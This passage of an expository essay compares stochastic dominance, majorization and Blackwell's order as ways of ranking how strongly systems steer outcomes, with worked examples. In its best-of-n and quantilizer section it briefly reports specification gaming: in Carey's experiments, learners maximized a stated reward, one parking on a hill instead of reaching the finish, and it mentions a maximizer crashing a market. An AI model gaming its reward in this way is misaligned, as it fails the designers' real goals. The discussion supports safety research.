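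First-order dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the list of outcomes gets longer. Economists have a weaker test that ranks more pairs, but it further assumes that the outcomes have values on a numerical scale and that the chooser dislikes risk, meaning they never prefer a gamble to getting its average value for certain. One system *second-order dominates* another if every such chooser who also prefers more to less would rank it at least as high. These choosers have utility functions that never decrease and are concave, meaning that each extra unit on the scale adds no more utility than the one before.

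Hadar and Russell, and separately Hanoch and Levy, published the main results in 1969. The test compares expected shortfalls. A system's expected shortfall is the average amount by which its results fall below a given threshold, counting zero for results that don't. One system second-order dominates another when its expected shortfall is no larger at any threshold. The expected shortfall equals the area under the cumulative probability curve up to the threshold, so textbooks often state the condition with an integral. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025), in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*, list both versions as equivalent. They also note that first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so every first-order ranking also holds under the weaker test.

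Shortfalls are enough because, on a finite scale, any concave utility function equals a constant minus a weighted sum of shortfalls below various thresholds. A system with the smaller shortfall at every threshold therefore has the higher expected utility, whatever the weights.

On the evenly spaced scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected shortfalls are:

| Expected shortfall below | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
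| Default | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Second outcome every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A2 now dominates the default, though it did not at first order. But A1 and A2 are still incomparable, because A1 has the smaller shortfall at 1 and 3, and A2 has a much smaller one at 2. Risk-averse choosers can therefore disagree about them. One who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome prefers A1, while one who thinks the second outcome is as good as the best prefers A2.

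A2 fails to dominate A1 only because it has a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome. If A2 reached the second outcome in those cases too, it would match the table's last row and dominate A1. Reaching the third outcome instead would not be enough. A2 would then average 1.99 against A1's 2, and a system with a lower average can't dominate at second order, because the choosers who must agree include one who is indifferent to risk and so prefers the higher average.

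### Spreads, noise and variance

A1 differs from a guaranteed second outcome in a particular way. It takes probability from the value 2 and moves it equally to 1 and 3, which leaves the average unchanged. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, gave the name *mean-preserving spread* to a shift of probability from the center toward both ends that keeps the average fixed. They asked when one prospect is riskier than another with the same average, and considered four answers:

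- The riskier prospect is the safer one plus noise that averages zero at every value.
- Every risk-averse chooser prefers the safer one.
- The riskier prospect has more weight in its tails.
- The riskier prospect has a higher variance.

The first three are equivalent once made precise. If two finite prospects have the same average and second-order dominance ranks them, a finite chain of mean-preserving spreads connects them. One of the original lemmas contained an error in constructing a spread. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected it in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, and the conclusions still hold. Abe (2024) gives a more direct way to build the chain in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*.

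Variance ranks every pair of prospects with the same average, but some risk-averse choosers reject its rankings. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one lottery pays 1, 2, 7 or 8 with equal chances, and another pays 0, 4, 4 or 10. Both average 4.5, and their variances are 9.25 and 12.75, so by variance the first is safer. But someone who has no use for anything above 4 prefers the second, because its average value to them is 3, compared with 2.75 for the first. Second-order dominance leaves the pair unranked, although Mao and colleagues show that adding the same independent noise to both can create dominance.

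### What the scale contributes

A ranking of outcomes doesn't fix the spacing between them, as amounts of money do, and changing the spacing changes the second-order verdicts. Suppose the third outcome is worth 1.98 instead of 1, still just below the second outcome's 2, so the ranking is unchanged. A1's shortfalls at 1.98, 2 and 3 are now 0, 0.01 and 0.51, against about 0.02, 0.02 and 1.02 for A2, so A1 dominates A2. On the scale 10, 2, 1, 0, A2 no longer dominates the default, because A2's average of 1.98 is below the default's 3.25.

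An observer without a scale might require second-order dominance on every scale that fits the ranking, which is equivalent to requiring first-order dominance. A risk-neutral chooser maximizes the average on whichever scale is in use, so varying the scale covers every utility function that respects the ranking. Second-order dominance can therefore rank more pairs than first-order dominance only because it uses a scale.

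Risk aversion needs its own justification. It is reasonable for a person investing savings, and may be reasonable for an observer who has to live with a system's results, but it is harder to defend as part of a measure of steering. A system built to find one spectacular result in a hundred tries may do so very effectively, yet a test based only on the preferences of risk-averse choosers can rank it below a system that reliably produces mediocre results.

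### Does ordinal optimization fail?

Bagiński concludes from A1 and A2 that comparing uncertain results requires values for the outcomes. Optimization then becomes the familiar problem of maximizing expected reward, and the ordinal definition adds little. Bagiński also finds it unnatural for the degree of optimization to depend only on an ordering in which the distances between neighbors have no meaning.

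Stochastic dominance leaves some systems incomparable, even in its second-order form. But an observer who knows only the ordering of outcomes can still compare them without utilities by using a fixed *quantile*, such as the result that each system matches or beats in 90 percent of runs. For A1 that result is the third outcome, and for A2 it is the second, so A2 ranks higher. *Quantile Maximization* develops this into a full theory of choice, in which using the lowest quantile means judging by the worst case and using the highest means judging by the best case.

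Someone has to choose the quantile, and the choice determines which system ranks higher. A2 does better at every position between the lowest 1 percent of runs and the halfway point, and A1 does better everywhere else. Bagiński raises a similar objection to using quantiles to summarize how a system does over time, because choosing the quantile adds a free parameter. First-order dominance avoids the choice by requiring a system to be at least as good at every quantile, so it can't rank A1 and A2.

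Dominance is still useful even though it leaves that pair unranked. It shows that A1 improves on the default by every standard consistent with the ranking of outcomes, and that A2 does not improve on it by every such standard. In A1's case, an observer can therefore tell, without assigning numbers to outcomes, that the system pushes the world up the ranking.

An incomplete ranking is a bigger problem for people who need to pick one system. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) identify it as one of two obstacles to using stochastic dominance in machine learning, where training normally maximizes or minimizes a single number. Although no model may dominate all the others, under mild conditions there is always at least one that no other model dominates, so the order can still rule out some candidates. Among A1, A2 and the default, for example, it eliminates only the default.

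### Best of *n* and the quantilizer

Families of systems make it easier to see how much dominance can settle. Suppose a system draws *n* options at random from the default and keeps the one that ranks highest, a method called best of *n*. Developers of language models use it when they generate several responses and keep the one that scores highest under a model trained to predict human preferences. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the option kept first-order dominates a single draw.

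A larger *n* always dominates a smaller one. A twentieth draw either beats the best of the first 19 and replaces it, or changes nothing. This is a matching of the kind described earlier, in which best of 20 never does worse than best of 19. If the options are finely ranked, with no ties, the chance that best of *n* reaches the default's top fraction *t* is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ, which rises with *n* for every *t* between 0 and 1.

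A *quantilizer* searches less aggressively, picking at random from the top share of the default, such as the top 10 percent. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a maximizer whose utility function omits something important can do great damage, such as crashing the stock market while trying to make money on it. Quantilizers also form a complete chain, because drawing from a smaller top share dominates drawing from a larger one.

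Comparisons between the two families are mixed.

| | Reaches top 1% | Reaches top 5% | Reaches top 10% | Expected bits | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| Best of 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% | 5.19 | 2.95 |
| Random draw from top 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The quantilizer dominates best of 10, although their chances of reaching the top 1 percent are so close (10 percent against 9.6) that rounding hides the difference. It is incomparable with best of 20, which is ahead for every target narrower than about the top 8 percent and behind for wider ones. In general, a random draw from the top share *q* dominates best of *n* exactly when *q* is no larger than 1/*n*. Best of *n* multiplies the chance of the very best options by nearly *n*, and the quantilizer multiplies it by 1/*q*, so best of *n* is ahead at the very top when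 *n* is larger than 1/*q*. Best of *n* can never dominate the quantilizer, because all *n* draws might fall outside the top share, which the quantilizer never leaves.

That limit of 1/*q* is also the quantilizer's safety feature. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never chooses any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the default does. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent therefore causes at most ten times the default's expected harm from any side effect, provided the harm is never negative. Best of 20 can choose the highest-ranked options nearly twenty times as often as the default does.

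Second-order dominance doesn't rank the quantilizer against best of 20 either. If the scale is the share of default options that a result beats, best of 20 has the higher average (0.952 versus 0.95), so the quantilizer can't dominate it. Best of 20 can't dominate the quantilizer because its worst case is lower.

All of these verdicts depend on the ranking used for the selection. A system can do better on one ranking and worse on another, as Carey's experiments with three simulated tasks show. In a car-driving task, a learner rewarded for moving right parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In all three tasks, the systems trained to maximize the stated reward scored well on it but poorly on the designer's real standard. The quantilizers did better than those systems on the real standard, but in two of the tasks they did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations,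 even though they selected the demonstrations that ranked highest on the stated reward.

The two scores in the table rank best of 20 and the quantilizer differently. Mroueh's analysis helps explain their scores in bits. With finely ranked options, the score of a random draw, measured in natural logarithms, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Best of *n* is the largest of *n* such draws, which averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For 20 draws this is 3.60, or 5.19 bits. A single draw from the default averages 1.44 bits, and the quantilizer's restriction to the top tenth adds log₂ 10, or 3.32, for a total of 4.76.

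The KL divergence of best of *n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or 2.95 bits for 20 draws. This formula is exact only for finely ranked options. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit for any *n*, while the formula grows without limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore uses the formula as an upper bound.

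Expected bits ranks best of 20 above the quantilizer because it gives more weight to results near the very top. KL divergence reverses that order because ruling out nine tenths of the options is a larger departure from the default.

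## The view that no ranking is needed: majorization

KL divergence puts the quantilizer ahead of best of 20 without using the ranking of the options. It measures only how far a system moves the probabilities. This can be defended, though it may look like a defect, because all decisions make some options more likely and others less likely. Majorization, a partial order built on this idea, compares how tightly two systems concentrate probability, so the observer doesn't need to know which outcomes are good.

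### Deciding as reducing uncertainty

Gottwald and Braun make this argument in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019). They treat decision-making as a search through a list of options, where searching reduces uncertainty but uses resources. A decision is uncertain if the decision-maker can give different answers on different occasions. The resources may be the calories a person burns while thinking, the time an algorithm takes or the number of samples it draws.

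In the simplest case, the decision-maker eliminates options from a list. With eight options and no reason to prefer any of them, each has a probability of 1/8. After four eliminations, the remaining four have a probability of 1/4 each, and after seven, only one option is left. The effort required depends on the method. Checking a long list item by item usually takes more steps than repeatedly halving a sorted one. With any method, narrowing the list further takes more effort than stopping.

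Counting the remaining options isn't enough, because a decision-maker can favor some options without ruling out the others. Gottwald and Braun therefore look for the smallest change to a set of probabilities that reduces uncertainty, and they treat every decision as a series of such changes.

Their argument concerns the probabilities of decisions, while a comparison of how strongly systems steer concerns the probabilities of outcomes. A gambler who always bets on red makes that decision with certainty, but whether he wins is still close to a coin flip. Applied to outcomes, the order measures only the certainty that remains after the environment adds its randomness, so a decisive system in a noisy environment can rank low.

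### Elementary computations

The smallest change has a counterpart in the study of income inequality. Economists call it a Pigou–Dalton transfer, or Robin Hood operation: a richer person gives a poorer one at most half the difference between their incomes, so the recipient does not end up richer than the giver. Applied to probabilities, such a transfer makes two outcomes closer to equally likely and so increases uncertainty. The reverse step, which Gottwald and Braun call an *elementary computation*, moves probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one, or between two equally likely ones.

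One distribution *majorizes* another if a finite number of elementary computations, together with any relabeling of the outcomes, can turn the second into the first. Any relabeling is allowed because swapping the probabilities of two outcomes doesn't change the overall uncertainty.

The default for A1 and A2 gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. Moving 0.25 from the second outcome to the best and 0.25 from the worst to the third produces A1's distribution, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Moving 0.49 from the third outcome to the best then gives (0.99, 0, 0.01, 0). A2's distribution is the same except for the labels, with 0.99 on the second outcome and 0.01 on the worst. A2 therefore majorizes A1, and both majorize the default. No series of elementary computations leads from A2 back to A1, so A2 strictly majorizes A1.

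A1 ranked higher on expected bits, and first-order dominance left the pair unranked. Majorization ranks them using even less information than dominance does, but it compares them on a different property.

### Other ways to state the order

The easiest way to test for majorization is to sort each distribution's probabilities from largest to smallest and add up the first *k*. One distribution majorizes another exactly when its sum is at least as large for every *k*.

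| Sum of the *k* largest probabilities | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

First-order dominance also compares running totals, but it adds both systems' probabilities in the order of the ranking, while majorization adds each system's probabilities in that system's own order.

An elementary computation can only raise these sums, so a distribution that majorizes another must pass the test. To prove the converse, suppose two sorted lists differ and one has sums at least as large as the other's. In that more concentrated list, find the last entry that is larger than its counterpart and the next entry after it that is smaller than its counterpart. Move the smaller of the two differences from the first entry to the second. At least one of the two entries now matches its counterpart,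 and the sums are still large enough to repeat the step. For example, two transfers of 1/12 turn (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) into (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). With *n* outcomes, *n* − 1 transfers are always enough, and reversing them gives the elementary computations that lead back to the more concentrated list.

Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws*, explain the sums with a casino. The owner wants to add a new game, in which gamblers may bet on any *k* outcomes and win if one of them comes up. A gambler who knows the odds will bet on the *k* most likely outcomes, so the sum of the *k* largest probabilities is the gambler's best chance of winning. The owner prefers one game to another if, for every *k*, it gives gamblers no better chance of winning. Majorization orders games the opposite way, as a rival who wants to bankrupt the owner would. If A1 and A2 were games,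 the rival would recommend A2, since a bet on its most likely outcome wins 99 percent of the time. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) uses the same kind of guessing game to define uncertainty.

Another test uses random scrambling. A *doubly stochastic matrix* is a table of probabilities for replacing each outcome with another, in which every row and every column sums to 1. The column condition keeps an even distribution even, so the scrambling can't make a distribution more concentrated. One distribution majorizes another exactly when some doubly stochastic matrix turns the first into the second. Applying any such matrix is equivalent to choosing a relabeling of the outcomes at random. For example, to get A1 from A2, toss a fair coin. On heads, replace the second outcome with the best and the worst with the third. On tails, replace the second with the third and the worst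 with the best. The best and third outcomes then each have a probability of 0.5. In *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1 Vector majorization and the permutohedron*, Nathanson (2021) proves that the sums, the matrices and the random relabelings all give the same order, a result that goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and to Rado.

The last test uses *convex* functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. It applies such a function to each probability and adds the results. One distribution majorizes another exactly when its total is at least as large for every continuous convex function. Squaring, for example, gives totals of 0.25 for the default, 0.5 for A1 and 0.98 for A2. Another convex function gives the negative of Shannon entropy. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome, so more concentrated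 distributions have less of it. The default has 2 bits, A1 has 1 and A2 has 0.08. With an even default over four outcomes, KL divergence is 2 minus the entropy, which explains the earlier scores of 1.00 and 1.92. Because A2 majorizes A1, no other convex function could have put A1 ahead.

Convex functions also connect majorization to risk. If the probabilities in a distribution were amounts of money, each equally likely to be paid out, an elementary computation would be a mean-preserving spread. A risk-averse person would rather draw from A1's list of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 than from A2's. Economists use a version of the order for functions as well as lists. *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2026) applies it to auctions and contests.

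### A gas that entropy would allow to gather

Since entropy is one of the convex-function scores, it never contradicts majorization. But it ranks pairs that majorization leaves unranked. Hack and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the physical chemist C. Alden Mead. A box with three compartments contains a gas. In one state of the gas, half the molecules are in the first compartment and half are in the second. In another, two thirds are in the first and one sixth are in each of the others.

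Suppose the gas starts in the half-and-half state and someone removes the walls. The gas cannot move to the other state by itself, even though its entropy would rise from 1 bit to about 1.25 bits. That change would require more molecules to gather in the first compartment, which is already as full as any other, and diffusion evens out differences instead of creating them.

Majorization doesn't allow the change. At *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, the sums are 1/2 and 1 for (1/2, 1/2, 0), and 2/3 and 5/6 for (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The gathered state has the larger sum at *k* = 1 but the smaller sum at *k* = 2, so the two states are incomparable, and neither can turn into the other through transfers from fuller compartments to emptier ones.

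Other convex functions rank this pair differently. The sum of squares is exactly 1/2 for both states. The sum of cubes is 0.25 for the half-and-half state and about 0.31 for the gathered one, so the gathered state is more concentrated by cubes but less concentrated by entropy. If these were the outcome distributions of two systems, the half-and-half system would steer more strongly by entropy, but only because of how entropy weighs a large lead on one outcome against the complete exclusion of another. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, concludes that entropy is an imperfect substitute for the underlying order, and for three or more outcomes no finite set of entropy-like scores that register every strict increase in concentration can reproduce it.

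Majorization isn't a perfect model of diffusion either, as Hack and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores which compartment is which, so a gas entirely in the first compartment ties with a gas entirely in the third. Under this order, each could turn into the other, but diffusion does not move a whole gas from one end of a box to the other.

### The most flattering goal

*What is Entropy?* (Brandsen, Geng and Gour, 2021) uses the same two distributions for a pair of loaded dice. A player chooses a die, names some faces before rolling it, and wins if one of them comes up. A player who can name one face should choose the die with probabilities (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and a player who can name two should choose the die with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0).

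They then let the number of guesses be random. Suppose the player gets one guess half the time and two guesses the other half. The most likely face always wins, the next most likely wins half the time and the last never wins, so their payoffs are in effect 1, 0.5 and 0. Both dice have an expected payoff of 0.75. By varying the chances of each number of guesses, the host can produce any list of payoffs between 0 and 1 that never increases from the most likely face to the least likely. The game therefore compares expected utilities, where the player chooses which face gets which payoff.

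The same freedom lets us interpret majorization in terms of goals. A list of utility values, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, becomes a goal once each value is assigned to an outcome. For each system separately, we choose the assignment that gives it the highest expected utility, so each is judged by the goal that suits it best. One distribution majorizes another exactly when its highest expected utility is at least as large for every list of values.

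If one of a system's outcomes is more probable than another but has a lower value, swapping their values raises expected utility by the difference in value times the difference in probability. The best assignment therefore gives the highest value to the most probable outcome, the next highest to the next most probable, and so on. The general result is Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's rearrangement inequality, which Nathanson also proves.

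Let *u*₁ ≥ *u*₂ ≥ … ≥ *u*ₙ be the values in descending order, and let *S*ₖ be the sum of the system's *k* largest probabilities. Then

most flattering expected utility = *u*ₙ + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)*S*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₃)*S*₂ + … + (*u*ₙ₋₁ − *u*ₙ)*S*ₙ₋₁

This is the formula from first-order dominance with *S* in place of *T*. The same proof shows that one system does at least as well as another on every list of values exactly when its sums are at least as large for every *k*.

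The three sets of utilities used earlier show how much the flattery matters.

| Utility values | A1, original goal | A2, original goal | A1, flattered | A2, flattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.5 | 2.99 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 8.91 | 9.5 | 9.99 |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 1.98 | 6 | 9.92 |

A2's flattered score exceeds A1's by 0.49 times the gap between the two highest values, so the scores are equal only when those values are equal. The original goals don't show this pattern because A2's most likely outcome ranked only second.

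The order can rank distributions only because values can be assigned separately. In *Subgroup Majorization*, Francis and Wynn (2013) study versions that permit only some relabelings, and the same result about best assignments holds for each. Suppose an observer allows swaps between the best and second outcomes, and between the third and worst, but no others. A1 and A2 are then incomparable, because A2 does better under a goal that values the upper half of the ranking, and A1 does better under one that values the lower half. If the observer allows no swaps, the order can't rank any two different distributions, since each makes some outcome more likely than the other does.

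Majorization is therefore suitable for an observer who doesn't know what either system is trying to do and is willing to assume that each is aiming for the outcomes it makes most likely. It is much less suitable for someone who cares which outcome occurs, because a system that always brings about the worst outcome ties with one that always brings about the best. Even a coin that always lands heads ranks as high as possible.

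### When it agrees with first-order dominance

In some settings, a system's real goal is also the one that makes it look most successful. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that chooses among actions with different estimated costs and gives up a fixed amount of expected utility to explore. The agent still gives each action at least as high a probability as any action with a higher estimated cost. The paper shows that majorization and first-order dominance are the same order under this condition.

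The reason is that if better outcomes are always at least as probable as worse ones, the *k* best outcomes are also the *k* most probable, so the two kinds of running total are equal. With three outcomes, two distributions are incomparable exactly when one gives a higher probability to both the best outcome and the worst. This is true of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which Gottwald and Braun give as an incomparable pair, and of the two states of the gas.

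One order can imply the other even when only one of the systems matches the ranking in this way. If the more concentrated system matches it, majorization implies first-order dominance, because the other system's chance of reaching the top *k* outcomes can't exceed the sum of its *k* largest probabilities. For example, if A2 had its 0.99 on the best outcome and its 0.01 on the second, it would dominate A1 as well as majorize it. If the less favorable system in a dominance comparison matches the ranking, dominance implies majorization.

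Without any such match, the two orders can rank the same pair in opposite ways. For example, a uniform default distribution first-order dominates a system that always produces the worst outcome, but that system majorizes the default.

### Measuring against an uneven default

Ordinary majorization puts the even distribution at the bottom, since every other distribution is more concentrated. It is therefore a natural measure of departure from a default only if the default is even. Suppose two outcomes have default probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and a system changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. Moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one is an elementary computation, but here it would move the probabilities back toward the default.

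*Relative majorization* corrects for this by dividing each outcome into pieces that are equally likely by default. In Gottwald and Braun's example, the default probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, so the outcomes consist of one, three and two pieces, each with a default probability of 1/6. If the achieved probabilities are 1/6, 3/4 and 1/12, spreading each evenly over its outcome's pieces gives one piece with 1/6, three with 1/4 each and two with 1/24 each. One system relatively majorizes another if its distribution over the pieces majorizes the other's in the ordinary sense.

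The result doesn't depend on how many pieces the observer uses, and a curve can show it without any. To draw the curve, we sort the outcomes by the ratio of achieved to default probability, from largest to smallest. We then add the outcomes one at a time, plotting their total default probability on the horizontal axis and their total achieved probability on the vertical axis, and join the points with straight lines. In the example the ratios are 1, 1.5 and 0.25, so we add the second outcome, then the first, then the third. The curve starts at (0, 0) and passes through (1/2, 3/4) and (2/3, 11/12) before ending at (1, 1).

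The curve's height at a given default probability is the highest achieved probability of any set of outcomes with that default probability. The straight lines between the plotted points correspond to counting one outcome as part of the set only some of the time. A system that does nothing has a diagonal line, and any other system's curve bends above it. One system relatively majorizes another exactly when its curve is nowhere lower. This makes the order a special case of Blackwell's, with two possible states of the world.

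The curve also connects the flattering goal to bits. A target with a default probability of 1/4 is a 2-bit target in Yudkowsky's sense. At 1/4 on the horizontal axis, the curve shows how often the system hits its best 2-bit target, meaning the one it hits most often. A1 hits its best 2-bit target half the time, and A2 hits its own 99 percent of the time. Both always hit their best 1-bit target. An observer who uses relative majorization can therefore choose a different target for each system, but the targets must be equally hard to hit by default.

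When the default is uneven, two systems can be incomparable even with only two outcomes. Hack and colleagues give an example with default probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. One system changes them to 11/12 and 1/12, and another to 1/3 and 2/3. The second system's curve is higher at a default probability of 1/3 (0.67 versus 0.46), but the first system's is higher at 2/3 (0.92 versus 0.83). Ordinary majorization would rank the first system higher because its probabilities are more uneven. Physicists call the relative version thermo-majorization and use it for systems in contact with a heat bath, where the equilibrium distribution is usually uneven.

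The other tests carry over with small changes. The scrambling must now leave the default unchanged, whatever it is. An elementary computation moves probability toward the outcome with the higher ratio of achieved to default probability. The convex-function test applies the function to these ratios and averages the results under the default. Scores of this form include KL divergence and the *squared divergence*, which is the average of the squared ratios minus 1.

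When options are finely ranked, best of *n* and the quantilizer both raise the probability of a better option by at least as large a factor as that of a worse one, so the best targets for each are always at the top of the ranking. Relative majorization then coincides with first-order dominance, so the earlier results carry over, and the top-10-percent quantilizer and best of 20 are still incomparable. Scores can therefore rank them in either order. KL divergence is higher for the quantilizer, but the squared divergence is higher for best of 20 (9.26 versus 9), because squaring gives extra weight to the large boost that best of 20 gives the very best options.

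### Bringing the utility function back

Gottwald and Braun use relative majorization to define the cost of a decision. A cost function is any score that is zero at the default and rises whenever a distribution moves strictly up the order. Different cost functions can assign different costs to the same decision. Under the squared divergence, picking one of four equally likely options in a single step costs 3, while choosing a pair and then an option within it costs 1 per step, for a total of 2. KL divergence gives 2 bits either way. Gottwald and Braun prove that KL divergence is the only cost function, apart from the choice of unit, for which the costs of the steps always add up to the cost of deciding in one step. They suggest that it may represent the part of the cost that no procedure can avoid.

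But a decision-maker that only reduced uncertainty would have no reason to favor one option over another. Gottwald and Braun therefore add a utility function and look for the highest expected utility within a given budget, or the lowest cost of reaching a given expected utility. With KL divergence as the cost, the solution multiplies each outcome's default probability by *e*^(*βU*), where *U* is the outcome's utility, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *β* represents the available resources. At *β* = 0 the decision-maker stays at the default, and as *β* grows, nearly all the probability ends up on the best outcome. As long as the utilities are not all equal, each increase in *β* moves the distribution strictly up the relative order. Any two decision-makers that differ only in *β* can therefore be compared, and every cost function ranks them in the same order.

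Garrabrant's score, described earlier, is the size in bits of the smallest shift that matches a system's expected utility. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that shift for A1 is the solution with a *β* of about 0.42. On this goal, A2 uses nearly twice as many bits as A1 and gets slightly less utility.

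## The view that reachable outcomes are what counts: Blackwell's order

A2 brings about the second-best outcome 99 times in 100. It may have been able to bring about any other outcome just as reliably, or this may be all it can do. The comparisons so far don't distinguish these cases, because they use only the distribution each system achieved.

The alternative is to compare everything the systems could bring about. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a system's *attainable set* contains every outcome distribution it could produce by following some policy. A lamp with a working switch can produce light or darkness. If the switch gets stuck on, only light remains in the set.

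What a system can bring about depends on what it can find out and what it can do. In 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare ways of finding things out, such as sensors. Comparing ways of acting works almost the same way in reverse, so it is easier to start with sensors.

### Sensors

A channel describes a sensor by listing the probability of each reading in each state of the world. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example with two states and three readings.

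| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A second sensor reads only low or high. It reads low with probability 0.75 in state 1 and high with probability 0.75 in state 2. Anyone who has the first sensor can imitate the second by tossing a fair coin to replace each middle reading with low or high. In state 1, this gives low with probability 0.6 plus half of 0.3, or 0.75. Adding noise to a signal after receiving it, as the coin toss does here, is called *garbling*.

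No garbling can turn the second sensor into the first, because adding noise can't make evidence stronger. If the two states start out equally likely, a low reading on the first sensor raises the probability of state 1 to 6/7, but a low reading on the second raises it only to 3/4.

This difference matters for some decisions but not for others. Someone who only has to guess the state will be right 75 percent of the time with either sensor. But suppose a correct guess wins 1, a wrong one loses 4, and the guesser may decline to bet. With the first sensor, the best policy is to bet on low and high readings and decline on middle ones, which gains 0.2 on average. With the second sensor, every bet loses 0.25 on average, so the best policy is never to bet.

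By Blackwell's theorem, garbling can turn one signal into another exactly when the first is at least as valuable as the second for every decision problem, whatever the actions, the utility function and the initial probabilities of the states. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a third equivalent condition, which links the other two: any strategy an agent can carry out with the second signal is also possible with the first.

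### Proving the theorem

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof based on one by de Oliveira. The proof compares two sensors, F and G, using a fixed list of actions and a positive initial probability for each state. An outcome here is a state of the world paired with the action taken. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action after each reading, so each policy produces a distribution over outcomes. A sensor's attainable set contains all the distributions that policies using that sensor can produce.

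Suppose first that garbling can turn F into G. An agent with F can then carry out any policy designed for G by garbling F's reading and acting on the result. So F's attainable set contains G's for any list of actions.

To prove the converse, suppose F's attainable set contains G's for every list of actions. Consider the list in which each action is to announce one of G's readings. An agent with G can announce the reading it sees. Since F's set contains the resulting distribution, some policy turns F's readings into announcements that have the same probabilities in each state as G's readings, and this policy is a garbling of F into G.

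It remains to connect attainable sets with value. One direction is immediate, because the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller one. For the other, suppose G can attain some distribution *q* that F can't. F's attainable set is convex, because an agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies, and it is also closed and bounded. A flat surface can always separate such a set from a point outside it. In two dimensions this surface is a line, and in higher dimensions it is a *hyperplane*. In algebraic terms, there are numbers *u*(*s*, *a*), one for each pair of state and action, such that

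sum of *u*(*s*, *a*) × *q*(*s*, *a*) > sum of *u*(*s*, *a*) × *p*(*s*, *a*) for every *p* in F's attainable set

Both sums are expected utilities, so an agent with utility function *u* would do strictly better with G than with F. If F is at least as valuable as G for every decision problem, no such *q* exists, and F's attainable set contains G's.

The initial probabilities make no difference to the ranking, since garbling depends only on the two channels.

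### More information is not enough

Sensors can also be scored by *mutual information*, which measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another on average. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 forum post about which information different agents would choose to keep, points out that a signal can't rank above another in Blackwell's order if it has less mutual information with the state, but having more doesn't guarantee a higher rank.

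One of the post's examples, a safe with a five-bit password, helps to show why. The safe explodes if someone enters the wrong password, so trying is only worthwhile when they are certain of it. Suppose all 32 passwords are equally likely. A sensor that reports the first digit provides 1 bit but never makes it safe to try. Another sensor, which reports only whether the password is 00000, provides about 0.2 bits but lets someone open the safe one time in 32. The first sensor is better for someone betting on the first digit, so Blackwell's order ranks neither above the other.

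A noiseless sensor sorts the states into groups and reports which group the state is in. One noiseless sensor ranks above another exactly when its groups subdivide the other's. Two noiseless sensors with the same number of groups are therefore incomparable unless their groups are identical.

QuantEcon describes Kihlstrom's version of the order, which uses the mean-preserving spreads that Rothschild and Stiglitz used to define risk. With even initial probabilities, the three-reading sensor leaves the probability of state 1 at 6/7, 1/2 or 1/7. The two-reading sensor leaves it at 3/4 or 1/4. The average is 1/2 for both sensors, but the first sensor's values are more spread out. In general, one signal ranks above another exactly when the beliefs it produces are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. With two states, the shortfall test for second-order dominance is enough to check this. More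 spread helps here because an agent can choose a different action for each belief.

### Levers

A lever works in the opposite direction from a sensor. Its channel lists the probability of each outcome for each action. A system with a lever can choose one action or randomize among several, so its attainable set contains each action's outcome distribution and all mixtures of these distributions.

One system's attainable set contains another's exactly when the first system can achieve at least as high an expected utility for every utility function over the outcomes. The proof is the same as the last part of the proof for sensors. If the first set contains the second, its best option is at least as good as the second's. If the second system can attain a distribution that the first can't, a hyperplane separates that distribution from the first system's set and gives a utility function for which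 the second system does better.

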